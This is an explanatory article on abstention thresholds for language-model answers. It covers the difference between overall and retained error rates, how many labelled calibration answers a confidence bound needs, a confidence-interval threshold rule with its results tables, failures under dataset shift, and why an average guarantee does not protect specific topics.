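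The same pair of models failed on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Answers the verifier accepted were right less often than the rest (15.2% compared with about 22%). Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged arguments it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate. With a stronger pair, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 59.0% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 31.0% of the rest.

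Detecting this reversal means comparing the accuracy of accepted and rejected answers, so an operator would need a labelled sample of similar questions to discover that the check had failed. The researchers, however, describe the reversal as a warning that works without known answers.

### Two meanings of a target error rate

Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions, answers 200 and gets 20 of those wrong. It has made errors on 2% of all questions, but 10% of its answers are wrong. The first rate equals coverage (20%) times retained error (10%), so a system can lower it just by answering fewer questions. If it answers only 20 questions and gets every one wrong, the first rate is still 2%.

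Users who see only the returned answers usually need to know the second rate. Some statistical guarantees cover only the first. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) describes one such guarantee, for a form of conformal abstention. An operator should check which rate a guarantee covers before relying on it.

### How many labelled answers a target requires

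Picking the loosest threshold that meets the target on labelled answers, as Phillips and colleagues did, is risky because those answers may contain unusually few errors by chance.

Suppose 59 calibration answers pass a threshold fixed in advance, and all are right. If the true retained error were 5%, the chance of seeing no errors would be

$$0.95^{59} = 0.0485$$

A higher error rate would make the result less likely. The operator can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the retained error is at most 5%. With 58 answers, the chance would be 5.1%, slightly too high for the same claim. If one accepted answer is wrong, the operator needs 93 accepted answers, and if two are wrong, 124. To claim an error of at most 1%, the operator needs 299 accepted answers without an error.

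These are counts of accepted answers only. If the filter accepts answers to a quarter of questions, the operator needs about 236 calibration questions to get 59 accepted answers. If the threshold is already fixed, only the accepted answers need labels.

### A confidence-interval rule

In July 2026, Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, turned this reasoning into a rule for choosing among several thresholds. For each one, let $n$ be the number of accepted calibration answers and $w$ the number of those that are wrong. The rule computes an upper bound on the true retained error, which should hold with probability $1 - \gamma$. One option is the Hoeffding bound:

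$$B_H = \frac{w}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{2n}}$$

The other is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which is the error rate $B$ at which the chance of seeing $w$ or fewer errors is exactly $\gamma$:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{w} \binom{n}{k} B^k (1 - B)^{n-k} = \gamma$$

With no errors among 59 answers and $\gamma = 0.05$, the Clopper-Pearson bound on the error rate is just under 5%, while the Hoeffding bound is 16%. Lowering the Hoeffding bound to 5% would take 600 answers without an error.

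Trying more thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one will look good by chance. So for an overall failure probability of $\delta$, the rule fixes $K$ thresholds in advance and uses $\gamma = \delta/K$ for each. It then picks the loosest threshold whose bound is within the target, or reports that the target is unattainable if none qualifies. With 20 thresholds and $\delta = 0.05$, a threshold needs at least 117 accepted answers to support a 5% target, even if none of them is wrong.

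A second check adds to this work. For example, ten confidence thresholds and ten thresholds for the second check give 100 combinations, each of which needs at least 149 accepted answers without an error. The operator also has to calibrate the complete system, because the second check changes which answers the system returns.

Dong and Shinnou tested the rule on seven open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, using semantic entropy as the score. They randomly split each dataset in half 100 times, each time setting the threshold on one half and measuring the error on the other. The table gives results for five models on TriviaQA with a target of 5% and the Clopper-Pearson bound. Coverage and retained error are averages over the splits in which the rule produced a threshold.

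| Model | Error without filter | Splits with a threshold | Coverage | Retained error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 1 | 30% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 66 | 24% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 96 | 39% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 100 | 72% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 100 | 62% | 4.0% |

Llama made more errors than Qwen2.5-14B without a filter but answered more questions with one, so semantic entropy must have ranked Llama's answers better. The rule cannot improve a poor ranking. If 8% of the answers with zero entropy are wrong, more calibration data will only confirm that a 5% error target is out of reach.

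The guarantee limits how often the rule returns a bad threshold, and finding no threshold counts as a success. So if the rule seldom finds a threshold, a large share of those it does find may be bad. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the rule found a threshold for Vicuna-13B in only 14 of the 100 splits, and the average retained error in those splits was 5.5%, above the target.

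The guarantee also assumes that the calibration answers and future answers are independent draws from the same population, that the model and its settings stay the same, and that the labels are right. On TriviaQA, the researchers counted an answer as right if its text was similar enough to the reference answer. The guarantee therefore applies to that similarity test, which could accept a wrong name that resembles the right one.

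The published algorithm also departs from the theorem by trying every calibration score as a threshold and using $\delta$ each time instead of $\delta/K$. Dong and Shinnou justify this by fixed-sequence testing, which examines thresholds in a set order without dividing $\delta$. But that method must stop at the first threshold that fails, whereas their algorithm continues and keeps the loosest one that passes. Retained error was within the target in nearly all of their experiments, so the practical effect may be small. An operator who wants the proven guarantee needs the version with thresholds fixed in advance.

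### What new data do to a threshold

A threshold can fail on harder questions even if the score separates right answers from wrong ones just as well. Suppose a filter accepts 60% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, the filter accepts 420 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so 6.7% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the model gets only 300 right, the same filter accepts 180 right answers and 70 wrong ones, and 28% are wrong.

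Kamath and colleagues showed in 2020 that a question-answering model's raw confidence can be unreliable on questions from outside its training domain. They trained a separate model to predict errors, and the error predictor improved when its training included known examples from outside the original domain.

In October 2026, Terven and colleagues tested how well two filters for Qwen3-14B transferred from TriviaQA to Natural Questions. Both estimate the probability that an answer is right. The first uses the model's own P(True) score, calibrated on 500 TriviaQA questions. The second is a learned selector, a version of the model trained on 8,000 graded TriviaQA answers and calibrated in the same way. The researchers used thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 on both datasets without recalibrating. The table combines the results from both thresholds.

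| Filter | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA retained error | Natural Questions coverage | Natural Questions retained error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

The error rate roughly tripled for both filters. At the 0.65 threshold, each returned answer had more than a 65% estimated chance of being right, so fewer than 35% should have been wrong. On Natural Questions, 63.2% of the P(True) filter's answers and 45.7% of the selector's were wrong. At 0.85, where fewer than 15% should have been wrong, the selector's error rate was 33.8%, and the P(True) filter returned only one answer, which was wrong.

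The ranking also got worse, with AUROC falling from 0.779 to 0.648 for P(True) and from 0.852 to 0.787 for the selector. Resetting the thresholds would therefore restore the error rate only at lower coverage than on TriviaQA.

The true error rates are probably lower, because Terven and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched a reference answer after minor clean-up. They reviewed 150 responses by hand and found that 40 marked as errors were right, 19 of them on Natural Questions. After these corrections, the selector still scored slightly below a system that never answers, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

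An operator can respond by labelling answers to some of the new questions and setting the threshold again. Xiao and colleagues found that recalibrating their judge on 5% of a new dataset was enough to match the accuracy and calibration of a judge trained on that dataset. This helps only if the operator notices that the questions have changed, so a deployed system needs newly labelled answers regularly.

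### Why the guarantee does not protect a particular group

A guarantee on retained error covers the average over all returned answers. Suppose a medical system returns 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong, which meets a 5% target. If 60 of the answers concern drug interactions and 30 of those are wrong, the error rate is 50% on that topic and 2.1% on everything else. If drug interactions later make up 20% of the returned answers, the overall error rate will rise to about 12%, even if the error rates for drug interactions and for everything else stay the same.

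The operator could set a separate threshold for drug interactions, but this needs enough labelled answers on that topic. About 6% of the returned answers are on drug interactions, so getting 59 of them takes about 980 returned answers. With half of the drug-interaction answers wrong, probably no threshold would satisfy the rule, and the system would have to abstain on the topic.

Separate thresholds work only for groups that the operator can identify without knowing the right answer. An operator can identify questions on a given topic or answers with zero semantic entropy, and can measure the error rate in either group. But nobody can set a threshold for misconceptions that every model repeats, because identifying one requires already knowing that the answer is wrong. A system can meet its 5% target even if all of its remaining errors are of this kind.
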